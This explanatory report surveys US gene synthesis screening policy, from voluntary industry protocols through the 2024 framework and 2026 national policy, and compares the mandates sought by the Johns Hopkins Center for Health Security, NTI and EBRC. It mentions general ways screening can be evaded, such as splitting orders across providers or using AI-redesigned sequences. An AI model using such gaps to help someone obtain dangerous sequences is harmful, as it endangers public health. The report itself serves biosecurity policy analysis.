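# The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and other US biosecurity groups on mandatory gene synthesis screening

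## What is gene synthesis screening, and whom do US rules cover?

Gene synthesis means making DNA or RNA to order. A customer uploads a sequence, and a company builds the molecule, chemically or with enzymes, and ships it. Laboratories use these synthetic nucleic acids every day to develop vaccines, enzymes and diagnostic tests. Because the same service could supply someone with parts of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin, many companies do gene synthesis screening, which means checking both the sequence and the customer before they ship.

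Screening is a response to the worry that synthesis makes dangerous pathogens easier to obtain. Someone who wanted such a pathogen once had to find it in nature or get it from a laboratory. Synthesis has removed that need, according to the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which announced the US government's current guidance to the industry. Ordered DNA is still a long way from a working pathogen, but it replaces the step of obtaining the pathogen itself, which locks and permits used to restrict.

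No US law requires every company that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids (a "provider") to screen its orders and customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS), a research center in the university's school of public health, and several other US groups want Congress to pass such a universal mandate. It would cover every order and every customer, no matter who pays.

### One order, step by step

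Suppose a laboratory orders a gene 1,200 nucleotides, or genetic letters, long. The provider's software starts with sequence screening, which compares short overlapping stretches of the order, called windows, with a database of known sequences. With 200-nucleotide windows, the length in the 2024 federal rules, this order contains 1,001 of them if the window moves one letter at a time. The software checks windows because a short dangerous stretch inside a long harmless sequence would barely affect a comparison of the whole.

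The software searches for a "sequence of concern", one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 rules counted a window as a sequence of concern if the known sequence it most resembled belonged to an agent that the federal government regulates. For domestic orders, these agents were those on the list of Biological Select Agents and Toxins. For international orders, they were those on the Commerce Control List, which governs exports. The software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so comparing DNA alone would miss a gene that someone had rewritten to produce the same protein.

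A sequence is exempt if it is identical to one in an unregulated organism. The anthrax bacterium, for instance, shares many of its everyday genes with unregulated relatives, and flagging each of them would give reviewers too many alerts to handle and no information about the customer. In its compliance guide for providers, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained that they could also set aside sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

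In customer screening, the provider checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. For an ordinary order, this can be a light check of name, institution and delivery address. If the order is flagged for a sequence of concern, someone at the provider decides whether the match is real and asks the customer what the material is for and who will handle it. Many such customers have a legitimate use, since people who study dangerous pathogens need those pathogens' genes. The provider ships the order if the answer is satisfactory, and otherwise can refuse the order and report it, in the United States usually to the FBI.

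A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA or RNA in the customer's own laboratory. Once the customer has the machine, there is no order to inspect or shipment to hold back, so any check has to happen when the manufacturer sells the machine or inside the machine each time someone uses it.

### From a voluntary protocol to federal guidance

Companies began screening before the government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when researchers chemically synthesized poliovirus, showing that a published sequence could be used to make a virus. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that companies could choose to use. Epstein and colleagues describe the steps government and industry have taken since then as reactive.

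In 2009 a group of companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed on a common screening protocol. The protocol binds only companies that join. It covers both sequences and customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed in 2010 with guidance for providers, which was also voluntary. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes both steps and the 2023 revision.

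That revision expanded both the sequences to be screened and the groups asked to act. HHS (2023) still recommended screening for regulated organisms and toxins, but added that screening should expand to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods allow. It also asked for ways to catch sequences designed to evade screening. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the HHS office for preparedness and response, the 2023 guidance recommends that customers and resellers, as well as providers, verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers should identify such sequences before the machine produces them. All of these measures remained voluntary.

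### The 2024 framework

The first US policy on synthesis screening with any force behind it came from President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence. In that order, Biden directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to act on screening, out of concern that AI might make biological design easier to misuse. OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024.

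Under the framework, agencies that fund life sciences research were to require grantees, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from providers and manufacturers that followed it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. A provider therefore had to screen only if it wanted federally funded customers. The first parts took effect on 26 April 2025, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, an online hub that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security built to help organizations comply.

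Providers and manufacturers showed that they complied with the framework by attesting to it, either on a CDC template or in another form. According to a forum post from the time, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, the statement had to cover sequence screening, customer screening, reports of suspicious orders to the FBI, record retention, and basic information security. Providers chose their own screening software, which could be commercial, open-source or homemade, and were to apply standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where these existed. Two providers could therefore make the same attestation but run checks of quite different quality, and a grantee choosing between them had little means of telling the difference.

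On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first requirements began, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace the framework. That deadline passed in early August with no replacement. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued that the order had created uncertainty about the framework's status where oversight needed strengthening. The order probably also stopped a change scheduled for 13 October 2026, when the framework was due to shrink the screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50. Agencies had still not replaced the framework by that date.

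### The 2026 national policy

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It replaces the 2024 framework and, once fully in force, will also replace the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance.

The 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"; Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, therefore overstates the change a little when it describes the new policy as making a voluntary practice compulsory for federally funded researchers. The larger change is that the government now vouches for providers, which vouched for themselves under the framework.

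NIST writes the standards and tests "screeners", the parties that run the sequence check. A provider can qualify as an "Adherent Supplier" if it sends its orders to a verified screener and meets the other conditions. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a briefing for research institutions, explains that HHS works with the Department of Agriculture to publish the list of these suppliers. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or as a subrecipient, must buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies on the list.

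The new duty may reach further than the old framework. The CHS hub described that framework as covering purchases made *with* federal life sciences money, while CITI Program and the Congressional Research Service describe the new duty as falling on *recipients* of such money. Taken literally, the new duty would stop a university laboratory with a federal grant from spending a private foundation's money at an uncertified provider. Whether it does will depend on how agencies word their grant conditions.

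The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists four main requirements for a provider to qualify: screening every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verifying customers, reporting flagged orders, and keeping records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is a nonprofit that campaigns for a wider law, so it has a stake in how the policy looks, but CITI Program, which has no such stake, gives the same threshold, duties and retention period.

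The threshold is a compromise between safety and workload. Laboratories order huge numbers of very short pieces of DNA, such as the primers of about 20 nucleotides used to copy DNA, and these reveal little about what the customer is making. A higher threshold would exempt fragments long enough to be worth joining together. Even with a threshold of 50 nucleotides, a buyer could evade screening by ordering many shorter pieces from several companies and assembling them, as the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt points out in Wang's article.

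NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, which the framework had left largely to providers. It will "red-team" screeners and suppliers by placing test orders or otherwise attacking the system to see what gets through. If NIST does this well, approved checks should be roughly consistent across companies.

The framework asked providers to report suspicious orders. Now the screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it could not resolve. A provider that wants to keep a customer therefore no longer decides alone whether to tell the government about an order. Authorities may also be able to see patterns across several companies if the reports are consistent enough to compare. NIST is to standardize the timing and procedure for reporting.

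The framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers, and the policy also controls their use. A machine must not run a job until a verified screener has authorized it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This rule applies only to new machines. Manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back or trade in machines that laboratories already own, Wang reports, so older machines will keep working as before.

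The penalties fall on recipients of federal money. The policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so an institution that takes grant money while breaking the purchasing rule risks a fraud case. It can also lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to route every DNA purchase through a central office.

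These requirements are not yet fully in force. They take effect in stages over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative also gives October 2027 as the date for full force. NIST must write the standards before it can verify a screener, and providers can't use a verified screener until then. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move to verified screening, doubts in Wang's article that the money is certain. If NIST runs late, either the purchasing rule will be delayed too or grantees will have very few approved suppliers to choose from.

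### Who falls outside

The 2024 framework and the 2026 policy both work through federal research funding, so neither covers buyers who receive none. A university laboratory with a federal grant must use a certified supplier, but a start-up funded by venture capital, a privately funded institute or a person working at home does not have to. The 2026 policy says that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative finds no detail or enforcement to support this.

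It is unclear whether certified suppliers must screen orders from private buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that suppliers must screen "every order" above the threshold to qualify, but also that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone but don't have to. These statements are consistent only if "every order" means every order from a federally funded customer. In practice, a company that has already paid for a verified screener may find it simpler to screen all orders, and Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to do so.

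A provider that sells only to private customers has no federal business to lose, and screening costs it money that a less careful rival can save. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Malicious buyers would also look for this kind of provider, since they can avoid a check by ordering from a company that doesn't screen.

No federal statute requires gene synthesis screening. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching US statute on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. The national policy is an executive document, so a later president can rewrite or replace it. President Trump ordered agencies to do so when the Biden-era framework had been partly in effect for only nine days. Two pending bills, S. 3741 in the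 Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would put screening into statute.

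## What has the Johns Hopkins center asked lawmakers to do?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has worked since the late 1990s to protect people from epidemics and disasters, according to *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (2023), by its director. Its staff come from fields including science, medicine, law and economics. In 2020 the center founded a bipartisan forum on Capitol Hill to brief Congress on pandemic preparedness.

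Since 2021, CHS staff have asked two state legislatures and Congress to make screening mandatory. Their main reasons, which have hardly changed, are that voluntary screening leaves gaps and puts the companies that pay for it at a disadvantage. They have been less consistent about whether the law should require providers to screen or require buyers to use only providers that do. Requiring providers to screen stops a malicious customer at every company the law can reach, but that may exclude some foreign companies. A requirement on buyers puts pressure on foreign companies too, because they lose American customers if they don't screen. But a malicious buyer would ignore it, so it works mostly by taking business away from providers that don't screen.

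### Two state bills

On 9 March 2021 Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and senior scholar at CHS, testified in favor of a Maryland bill that combined the two duties. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1256* (2021) would have required the state health department to write screening guidelines by January 2023 and certify companies from January 2024, with a review at least every two years. Providers would have needed certification to make synthetic DNA or RNA for customers in Maryland or to distribute it there, and manufacturers would have needed it to build synthesis equipment in the state. The penalty for operating without certification would have been $1,000 a day. The bill would have bound buyers only if they received state resources, including money, labor and the use of facilities. Those buyers would have had to buy only from certified companies, and the state could have cut off all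 its support while they broke the rule.

Gronvall (2021), in *Testimony of Gigi Gronvall, PhD*, argued that requiring every company to screen would end the disadvantage of those that pay to do it. She also cited a 2018 National Academies report, from a committee she had served on, that counted the synthesis of known pathogens, particularly small viruses, among the most pressing biodefense risks. She conceded that the bill would apply only to Maryland's own funds and companies, although the trade is international, and hoped that the federal government would follow. The bill's text seems to have gone a little further than she said, since it covered anyone making DNA for delivery to a Maryland customer. She told the committee that the opinions were her own and not necessarily the university's.

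The Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, opposed the bill. In *OPPOSE*, its letter to the committee (Kasemeyer, Wise and Kauffman, 2021), the council agreed that the matter should be "carefully regulated" but wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. It also pointed out that the bill exempted research scientists who make DNA for themselves or for other scientists, but left unclear whether this covered core labs, which are shared facilities where technicians make DNA for many research groups. The sponsor withdrew the bill on 5 April 2021, according to LegiScan's *MD HB1256* (2021).

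California went further, but its law was much more limited than the one Gronvall had described. She had supported one bill there in July 2021, in *Testimony of Gigi Gronvall on AB70 "Gene Synthesis Providers"* (2021). On 8 June 2022 she spoke for another, AB 1963, before the state Senate's education committee. Gronvall (2022), in *Hearing to Discuss AB1963 "Gene Synthesis Providers"*, said the bill would require companies to screen their orders and would require customers to use only companies that screen.

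AB 1963 became law that August as a rule about university purchasing. It required the California State University, and asked the University of California, to write guidance on buying from providers that guard against misuse, according to the University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products*. Legislators may have narrowed the bill after Gronvall spoke, since the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1963* (2022) records a Senate amendment six days after the hearing. Or the bill may already have been narrower than she said.

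The law had some practical effect. The University of California issued its guidance in April 2023, with a sample form for suppliers to attest to their screening, and the two university systems keep a joint list of suppliers. The White House took the same approach in its 2024 framework. California legislators have since returned to proposing requirements for companies. A 2026 bill, AB 1864, would bar providers and benchtop manufacturers from selling in the state unless they follow the 2024 framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026).

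### From grantees to every buyer

In *Strengthening Security for Gene Synthesis* (November 2022), Gronvall made seven recommendations to governments. The first was to require their life science grantees to buy from companies that screen. This proposal was more modest than either state bill as she had described it. It would not have applied to privately funded buyers, and she named no agency to enforce it.

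Two of the other recommendations were about who counts as a provider. Gronvall wanted the term to include makers of benchtop synthesizers, because a customer who uses such a machine becomes the provider. She also wanted it to include firms that buy genes, modify them and resell them. Otherwise, the original provider might check the firm in the middle while nobody checks the person who ends up with the DNA.

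She asked governments to set minimum standards covering the pathogens they already regulate, but to let companies choose their own databases. Her other recommendations were to fund cheaper ways to screen short pieces of DNA, work out how to check customers across borders, and persuade other countries to adopt screening. She described these as "multiple, partial solutions", and they included no requirements for private buyers.

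Four months later, Congress was preparing to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), the law behind several federal preparedness programs, and the center sent the House its suggestions. Its *Summary of Center for Health Security RFI Submission for PAHPA Reauthorization* (2023) recommends that Congress order HHS to issue a regulation requiring providers and manufacturers to screen all customers and incoming orders, and requiring all purchasers to order only from companies that do. This is the broadest of the center's requests. It came from the center itself, so no disclaimer about personal opinions applies to it.

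Inglesby asked for only one of the two duties when he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI in health care on 8 November 2023, nine days after President Biden signed the executive order that led to the 2024 framework. He recommended that Congress give HHS the authority and resources to require anyone buying synthetic nucleic acids, "regardless of the funding source", to use a provider or manufacturer that screens both orders and customers. Under his proposal, HHS would also set up ways to verify that manufacturers and purchasers complied.

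Inglesby said this needed Congress because, as he understood it, the executive branch had no authority over purchases by people who take no federal money. That would explain why Biden's order covered only federally funded buyers. Inglesby's supporting argument was largely about companies. He warned that malicious actors could exploit those that don't screen, and he called for mandatory screening policies for providers. He probably put the duty on buyers anyway because the order already worked through purchasing, so removing the funding condition was the simplest way to cover everyone. He chose HHS because it is by far the largest government funder of life sciences research.

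Inglesby also cited a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 61% of Americans supported extending the rule to all buyers and 12% did not. The poll is some evidence that the idea is popular, but not that the rule would work or be affordable. One difficulty for his proposal was that around 60% of the gene synthesis market was outside North America. He accepted that people in the US could order from foreign companies and that an outbreak abroad could reach the US, so he also wanted the executive branch to seek an international agreement.

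Like Gronvall in Maryland, he said he was giving his own opinions, not necessarily the university's. But he added that his center had been calling for buyers to use companies verified to be screening carefully, so he and the center seem to have agreed on this point.

### Working with the 2024 framework

When the framework came out in April 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped people comply with it while pointing out what it lacked. *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, part of the center's compliance hub, offers providers and manufacturers a checklist of six actions, a list of screening tools and a sample attestation form.

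Amanda Mui of CHS listed the gaps in a June 2024 conference poster, *Increasing Gene Synthesis Security*. She noted that nobody checked whether providers did what they attested to. The Department of Homeland Security was to develop a way to stress-test them, but she expected that to take some time. The framework didn't cover private laboratories, and it was unclear whether it could apply to benchtop machines sold before it took effect. Mui wrote that around 80% of providers had agreed to screen, but that this gives limited comfort if people with bad intentions know which companies are in the other 20%.

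Mui's recommendation on private buyers was weaker than what the center had asked of Congress a year earlier. She wrote that governments should make screening mandatory for federally funded research and "consider extending" it to the private sector. The audience may explain some of the difference. Her poster was for a global health conference and drew partly on work with specialists from Kenya, the Philippines, Indonesia and India, who had found no national policy on the misuse of gene synthesis in their countries. A rule for publicly funded laboratories is a plausible first step for a government without such a policy.

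In 2025 the center again asked Congress for full coverage in a one-page brief, which exists in two versions. In the January version, *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025), the center proposed writing the framework into law and extending it to all providers, so that every US customer would have to use a company that followed it. The center also asked for federal money to offset the initial costs of screening, particularly for smaller providers.

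By April, the center had revised *Gene Synthesis Screening* to ask Congress to extend the framework to "all entities that purchase synthetic nucleic acids", which moves the duty from the seller to the buyer. In a heading just above that sentence, the center still called on Congress to "require all providers to adhere to the framework". In the revision, it also asked Congress to fund NIST to develop a screening standard, and no longer asked for help with companies' costs. Neither version named an agency to enforce the law.

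The center may not have seen much difference between the two wordings, since the framework used a rule for buyers to make providers screen. In a statute, the difference would be considerable. If the law put the duty on buyers, the government would have to enforce it against every start-up and private laboratory that orders DNA, and a company that shipped an unscreened order might have broken no law.

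In April, the center argued that a law covering everyone would close the "remaining 25% risk gap", because "an estimated 75% of life sciences research is federally funded". It noted that the 75% figure was from late 2024.

### A duty on companies

Jassi Pannu, a physician and senior scholar at CHS, testified to a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025, when the replacement for the 2024 framework was four months overdue. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (Pannu, 2025), she suggested that the subcommittee call for the replacement's release. She also pointed to a less noticed part of President Trump's May 2025 order, which directed officials to draft a legislative proposal for screening that would cover people without federal funding.

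Her own proposal was the last of five recommendations in testimony mostly about AI. She said Congress should require providers of synthetic genes and manufacturers of synthesis equipment to screen orders and customers, and should give oversight to a single agency, such as the Department of Commerce or HHS. She did not ask for requirements on buyers. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, when Representative Russ Fulcher asked what Congress should do about the threats the order addressed, she answered that it could advance legislation to make screening mandatory across the US. She too said in her written testimony that the opinions were her own.

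Naming Commerce as an enforcer fits the shift from regulating buyers to regulating companies. HHS is an obvious enforcer for a rule about buyers because it funds many of them. A rule for companies is closer to ordinary industrial regulation, and Commerce already contains NIST, which writes the technical standards. Pannu did not give these reasons, and she left HHS in as an option.

Like Gronvall in 2021, she argued that binding federal rules would keep responsible companies from being undercut. Voluntary support had grown since then. More than 30 leading providers had committed to screening, and more than 150 signatories of a statement on AI and protein design had promised to buy only from providers that screen. These commitments show that screening is workable for a good part of the market, but the companies a law would change are those that haven't committed, and they may find screening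 harder to adopt.

Six weeks after the hearing, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741. In their 2026 policy brief, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins of CHS call S. 3741 the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. In June 2026 Inglesby signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

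### The market as enforcer

The policy brief came out online in August 2026, before the new national policy. Mehta and Hopkins want "enforceable domestic requirements" for providers and equipment manufacturers, and they point to the Senate bill for an enforcement mechanism. Their main addition is a way to reach foreign companies. By their figures, US buyers account for around 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, so any company that wants those customers would have to meet US rules wherever it is based. A duty on providers would then reach some of the foreign companies that a duty on buyers would, at least those that want to sell to Americans openly.

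Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The difference between 30–40% and half has to come from foreign companies that, once they have a system for screening American customers, also screen their others. Some probably would, but the source that Mehta and Hopkins cite is a note about federal funding of US research. It isn't evidence of how foreign companies would behave, so "roughly half" is better read as a guess.

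The brief's position on standards is close to Gronvall's 2022 advice against prescribing a database. Mehta and Hopkins expect lists of dangerous sequences to go out of date as AI tools make it easier to design sequences that match nothing on the list. They prefer standards based on what a screening tool can detect and what a sequence can do, and they warn that without tested ways to measure these, mandates could become "compliance exercises without substantive security value". This also gives a reason for the center's 2025 request to fund NIST, because a screening mandate achieves little if nobody can tell whether the screening is good.

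Mehta and Hopkins are more open than the earlier CHS documents about how a mandate could harm the industry. Large providers can afford to comply, and the rules might keep smaller rivals out, a form of regulatory capture. In January 2025 the center wanted federal money to help small providers with their costs. Mehta and Hopkins would instead build up the market for third-party screening, so that small companies can buy the service rather than develop their own. They suggest tax incentives and export credit for screening companies, nearly all of which are American, and certification backed by NIST.

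The paper also warns that requiring third-party screening too quickly could constrict the market, and that reliable tests and enough screening companies should come first. It argues that screening is now mature enough for broader requirements, including for small providers. Its evidence is mainly NIST's progress in testing screening tools, which bears more on whether the tools work than on whether small companies can afford them. NIST has less than a year to carry out its part of the November policy, which will be an early test of whether screening is mature enough.

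The brief also argues differently from the earlier testimony. In 2021 Gronvall invoked COVID-19 and Ebola, and in 2023 Inglesby spoke mainly of AI. Mehta and Hopkins present screening as a national security measure and an American export industry, which they compare to the drug-testing firms that developed around the Food and Drug Administration's strict standards. They may have chosen these arguments with Congress in mind, since they describe Congress as enacting fewer bills than ever and hope that combining security with industrial growth can get one passed.

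Gronvall had reservations about the national policy when it appeared in November. According to Wang's summary of the *Science* report, she objects that it applies only in the US and leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. She also worries that it concentrates on synthetic DNA when there are many other ways to alter DNA, which a universal mandate for synthesis screening would not cover either. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Her colleagues had spent three years asking Congress to close the gap for privately funded buyers, but the summary attributes the complaint about that gap to Kevin Esvelt, not to her.

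## What do the other groups want, and where do they differ?

Like the Johns Hopkins center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants a law that covers private orders as well as federally funded ones. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit partnership of researchers, companies and government, has asked for less in its own papers. It wants better federal guidance, tests of how well providers screen, and a purchasing rule for people who spend federal research money. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute in Washington, has worked on what a provider should do once its software flags an order. People from all of these groups signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, though the groups' own documents differ more than their shared support for the letter suggests.

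### Deciding on a flagged order

EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) cites a 2015 estimate that providers flag about 5% of orders. A mild hit could take one or two hours to resolve, and a serious one several. A company with 1,000 orders a week would spend 50 to 100 hours a week on follow-up even if every hit were mild. As synthesis gets cheaper and labor doesn't, follow-up makes up more of the price of an order, and companies that skip it gain a larger advantage.

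The people who do this work are often customer service staff, and EBRC thought they might hesitate to question a scientist about an experiment. They also may not know who is ordering, because researchers in a laboratory often share one account and distributors may not want to reveal their clients. EBRC suggested personal passcodes for shared accounts, and contracts that require distributors to name the end user when an order raises concern. It doubted that requiring the head of the laboratory to approve every order would help much, since busy scientists would probably approve orders without reading them.

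Another idea was to look for unusual orders, as credit card companies look for unusual spending. EBRC saw a problem with this too, because in 2020 such a system could have flagged the thousands of laboratories that began ordering SARS-CoV-2 sequences but had never worked on coronaviruses.

Even when a company rightly refuses an order, the refusal may achieve little, because the customer can try another company. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have a way to warn each other but very rarely use it. EBRC did not know whether this is because worrying orders are rare or because companies dislike sharing business information.

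The Council on Strategic Risks published a paper titled *Supporting Follow-Up Screening for Flagged Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's compliance hub dates it 7 May 2024, eight days after the White House released its framework. Judging by its title, the paper is about practical support for providers rather than a legal mandate. The clearest sign that people at the council want a mandate is that two of them signed the open letter two years later.

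To help providers decide, EBRC suggested in early 2025 that a body such as NIST draw up a table matching the danger of a sequence to the evidence a customer must supply. It also raised the possibility of certificates that would let trusted customers order certain sequences without repeating the same checks. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), its June comment on President Trump's order, sets out a fuller procedure. Providers would verify every new customer's identity and ask with each order whether it contains a sequence of concern. Customers who answer yes could send proof of a legitimate use at once and skip the later questions. This would mainly save honest customers time, since malicious customers can answer no.

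If the provider could not establish that the customer was legitimate, it would refuse the order. It would report the refusal to the FBI if it also had reason to think the customer might break the law, even by accident. EBRC had heard that providers differ widely in what they report, so it asked NIST to work out reporting thresholds with the industry.

### Standards before a mandate

EBRC's 2022 paper made three requests of the federal government. HHS should update its 2010 guidance by the end of that year and revise it every three to five years. The government should develop ways to measure how well screening works, including how often it misses a dangerous sequence or flags a harmless one. And by October 2023, people spending federal research money should have to buy from companies that screen.

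EBRC considered regulation but decided not to ask for it yet. It argued that going straight from voluntary guidance to enforcement might not leave regulators time to write rules precise enough to enforce. In one of its examples, a customer orders a sequence whose closest match is a disease-causing gene from a regulated pathogen, but only 60% of the amino acids are the same. In another, a customer orders a complete regulated gene with one key part altered and cites published work suggesting that the change makes it harmless. Two careful companies could decide such cases differently, and a regulator would have trouble determining which one had broken the law.

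EBRC had two further worries about moving too fast. Strict US rules could slow American research and hurt American companies without reducing the risk from abroad. If courts used the official standard to decide liability, companies might screen only for what it listed. A very broad standard could instead lead companies to make almost harmless sequences hard to buy.

These are good reasons to write a mandate carefully, but weaker reasons to limit it to federal grantees. A purchasing rule needs a standard too, because someone has to decide which companies qualify. EBRC acknowledged this, and proposed that certified companies screen for regulated organisms and toxins, check customers against the government's list of restricted parties, develop ways to screen short pieces of DNA, and keep records for eight years. But if the standard is wrong, a company that fails it loses some customers under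 a purchasing rule, while under a universal mandate it may have to stop selling.

EBRC also criticized California's AB 70, which Gronvall had supported in 2021, for exempting DNA that an organization makes for its own use. Under that exemption, a university with a benchtop machine could have had thousands of users whose sequences nobody checked. The legislature passed AB 70, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach to an international problem. The successor bill, AB 1963, was probably narrow from the start, because EBRC described it in April 2022 as a purchasing rule for university campuses. Two months later, Gronvall told a Senate committee that it would require companies to screen.

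The 2022 paper also described a more ambitious idea, which EBRC did not formally recommend. Every provider operating in the US would send its orders to one independent screener. A customer refused by one provider could no longer try another, and the screener might notice someone buying the pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies. But anyone who found a way past that screener could then order from any company, and providers would be reluctant to share so much business information. The verified screeners in the 2026 national policy offer some of the same benefits, and if there are several of them, a weakness in one would matter less.

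### How to test a provider

With NIST's support, EBRC held six online workshops and a two-day meeting on these problems in 2024 for providers, software developers, researchers and officials. The resulting report works within the 2024 framework, which had already adopted the purchasing rule EBRC asked for in 2022. EBRC found that providers had no way to measure how well their screening worked. It recommended that a trusted third party assess the screening, and that developers regularly test their software against sequences that AI tools have redesigned to look unfamiliar while keeping their function. It also asked Congress to have NIST keep working with the industry on standards.

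A shared database of dangerous sequences would make screening more consistent, but someone would have to pay for it and decide what goes in. A database that covers more than the regulated pathogens could help an attacker, and the participants disagreed about how widely to share one.

In its June 2025 comment, EBRC used this work to propose what the framework's replacement should require. It argued that the government should test only what somebody can already measure. Sequence screening qualified because NIST had built a set of test sequences and the industry generally supported the pass marks. EBRC wanted federal grantees to buy only from providers that had passed an outside test by 1 January 2026, or by April if necessary. Providers would still just declare that they followed the rules on customer checks, reporting, record-keeping and information security.

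EBRC compared three ways of testing providers' screening, including proficiency tests and audits. In a proficiency test, an assessor sends the provider a set of sequences to screen and scores the results for accuracy and for recall, the share of dangerous sequences caught. This is the easiest test to run, but the provider knows it is being tested, and the test doesn't measure how staff treat a suspicious customer. In an audit, an auditor visits the company and can examine everything, including its records and computer security. Audits cost more, require companies to open private files, and depend on the company keeping honest records.

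In a stress test, someone places real orders under different customer profiles and watches what the company does. This comes closest to what an attacker would do, but it is awkward to arrange. The testers need believable names, addresses and means of payment, and a company that screens well may report them to the FBI. EBRC wanted assurances from the FBI about how it would handle such reports. EBRC was already running its own stress test, so it had some stake in the government adopting the method, but it recommended proficiency tests first.

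EBRC also wanted to narrow the definition of a sequence of concern for bacteria and fungi to genes that experiments had shown to cause or worsen disease. That would spare companies many false alarms over genes for ordinary growth, but it would miss any dangerous gene that nobody has yet tested. Within 18 months, the definition was to move beyond lists of organisms and reflect how hazardous each sequence is.

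By mid-2025, the 2022 objection that regulators lacked a precise standard was therefore much weaker for sequence screening. It still applied to customer screening, for which EBRC thought a comparable test was 12 to 18 months away, given enough resources. EBRC did not ask for a wider law, but that may be weak evidence of its view of one, because it was commenting on an executive framework, which could hardly have bound private buyers.

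### One law for every seller

NTI asked Congress for a legal mandate earlier and more directly. Jaime Yassif, its vice president for biological policy, testified to the House on 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden's executive order (Yassif, 2023, *Testimony of Jaime M. Yassif at U.S. House Hearing*). She wanted the law to require both providers and makers of benchtop synthesizers to screen sequences and customers. She said the requirement should take effect within two years, to give companies time to prepare.

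Three weeks later, Inglesby asked the Senate to put the duty on buyers. Yassif saw a rule for buyers only as a supplement. She suggested that government-funded institutions buy from companies that screen, so that those companies would have enough business to pay for screening. She also proposed tax incentives or grants. These proposals address part of EBRC's concern about cost. Like EBRC, she asked the government to help decide which sequences are dangerous, but she did not make a finished test a condition of the mandate.

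As evidence of the gap, Yassif cited the US score of 50 out of 100 for oversight of dual-use research (research that others could misuse) in the Global Health Security Index. The US scored low mainly because it did not legally require screening. NTI and the Johns Hopkins center produce the index together, so the score mostly restates their view that a country should have such a law.

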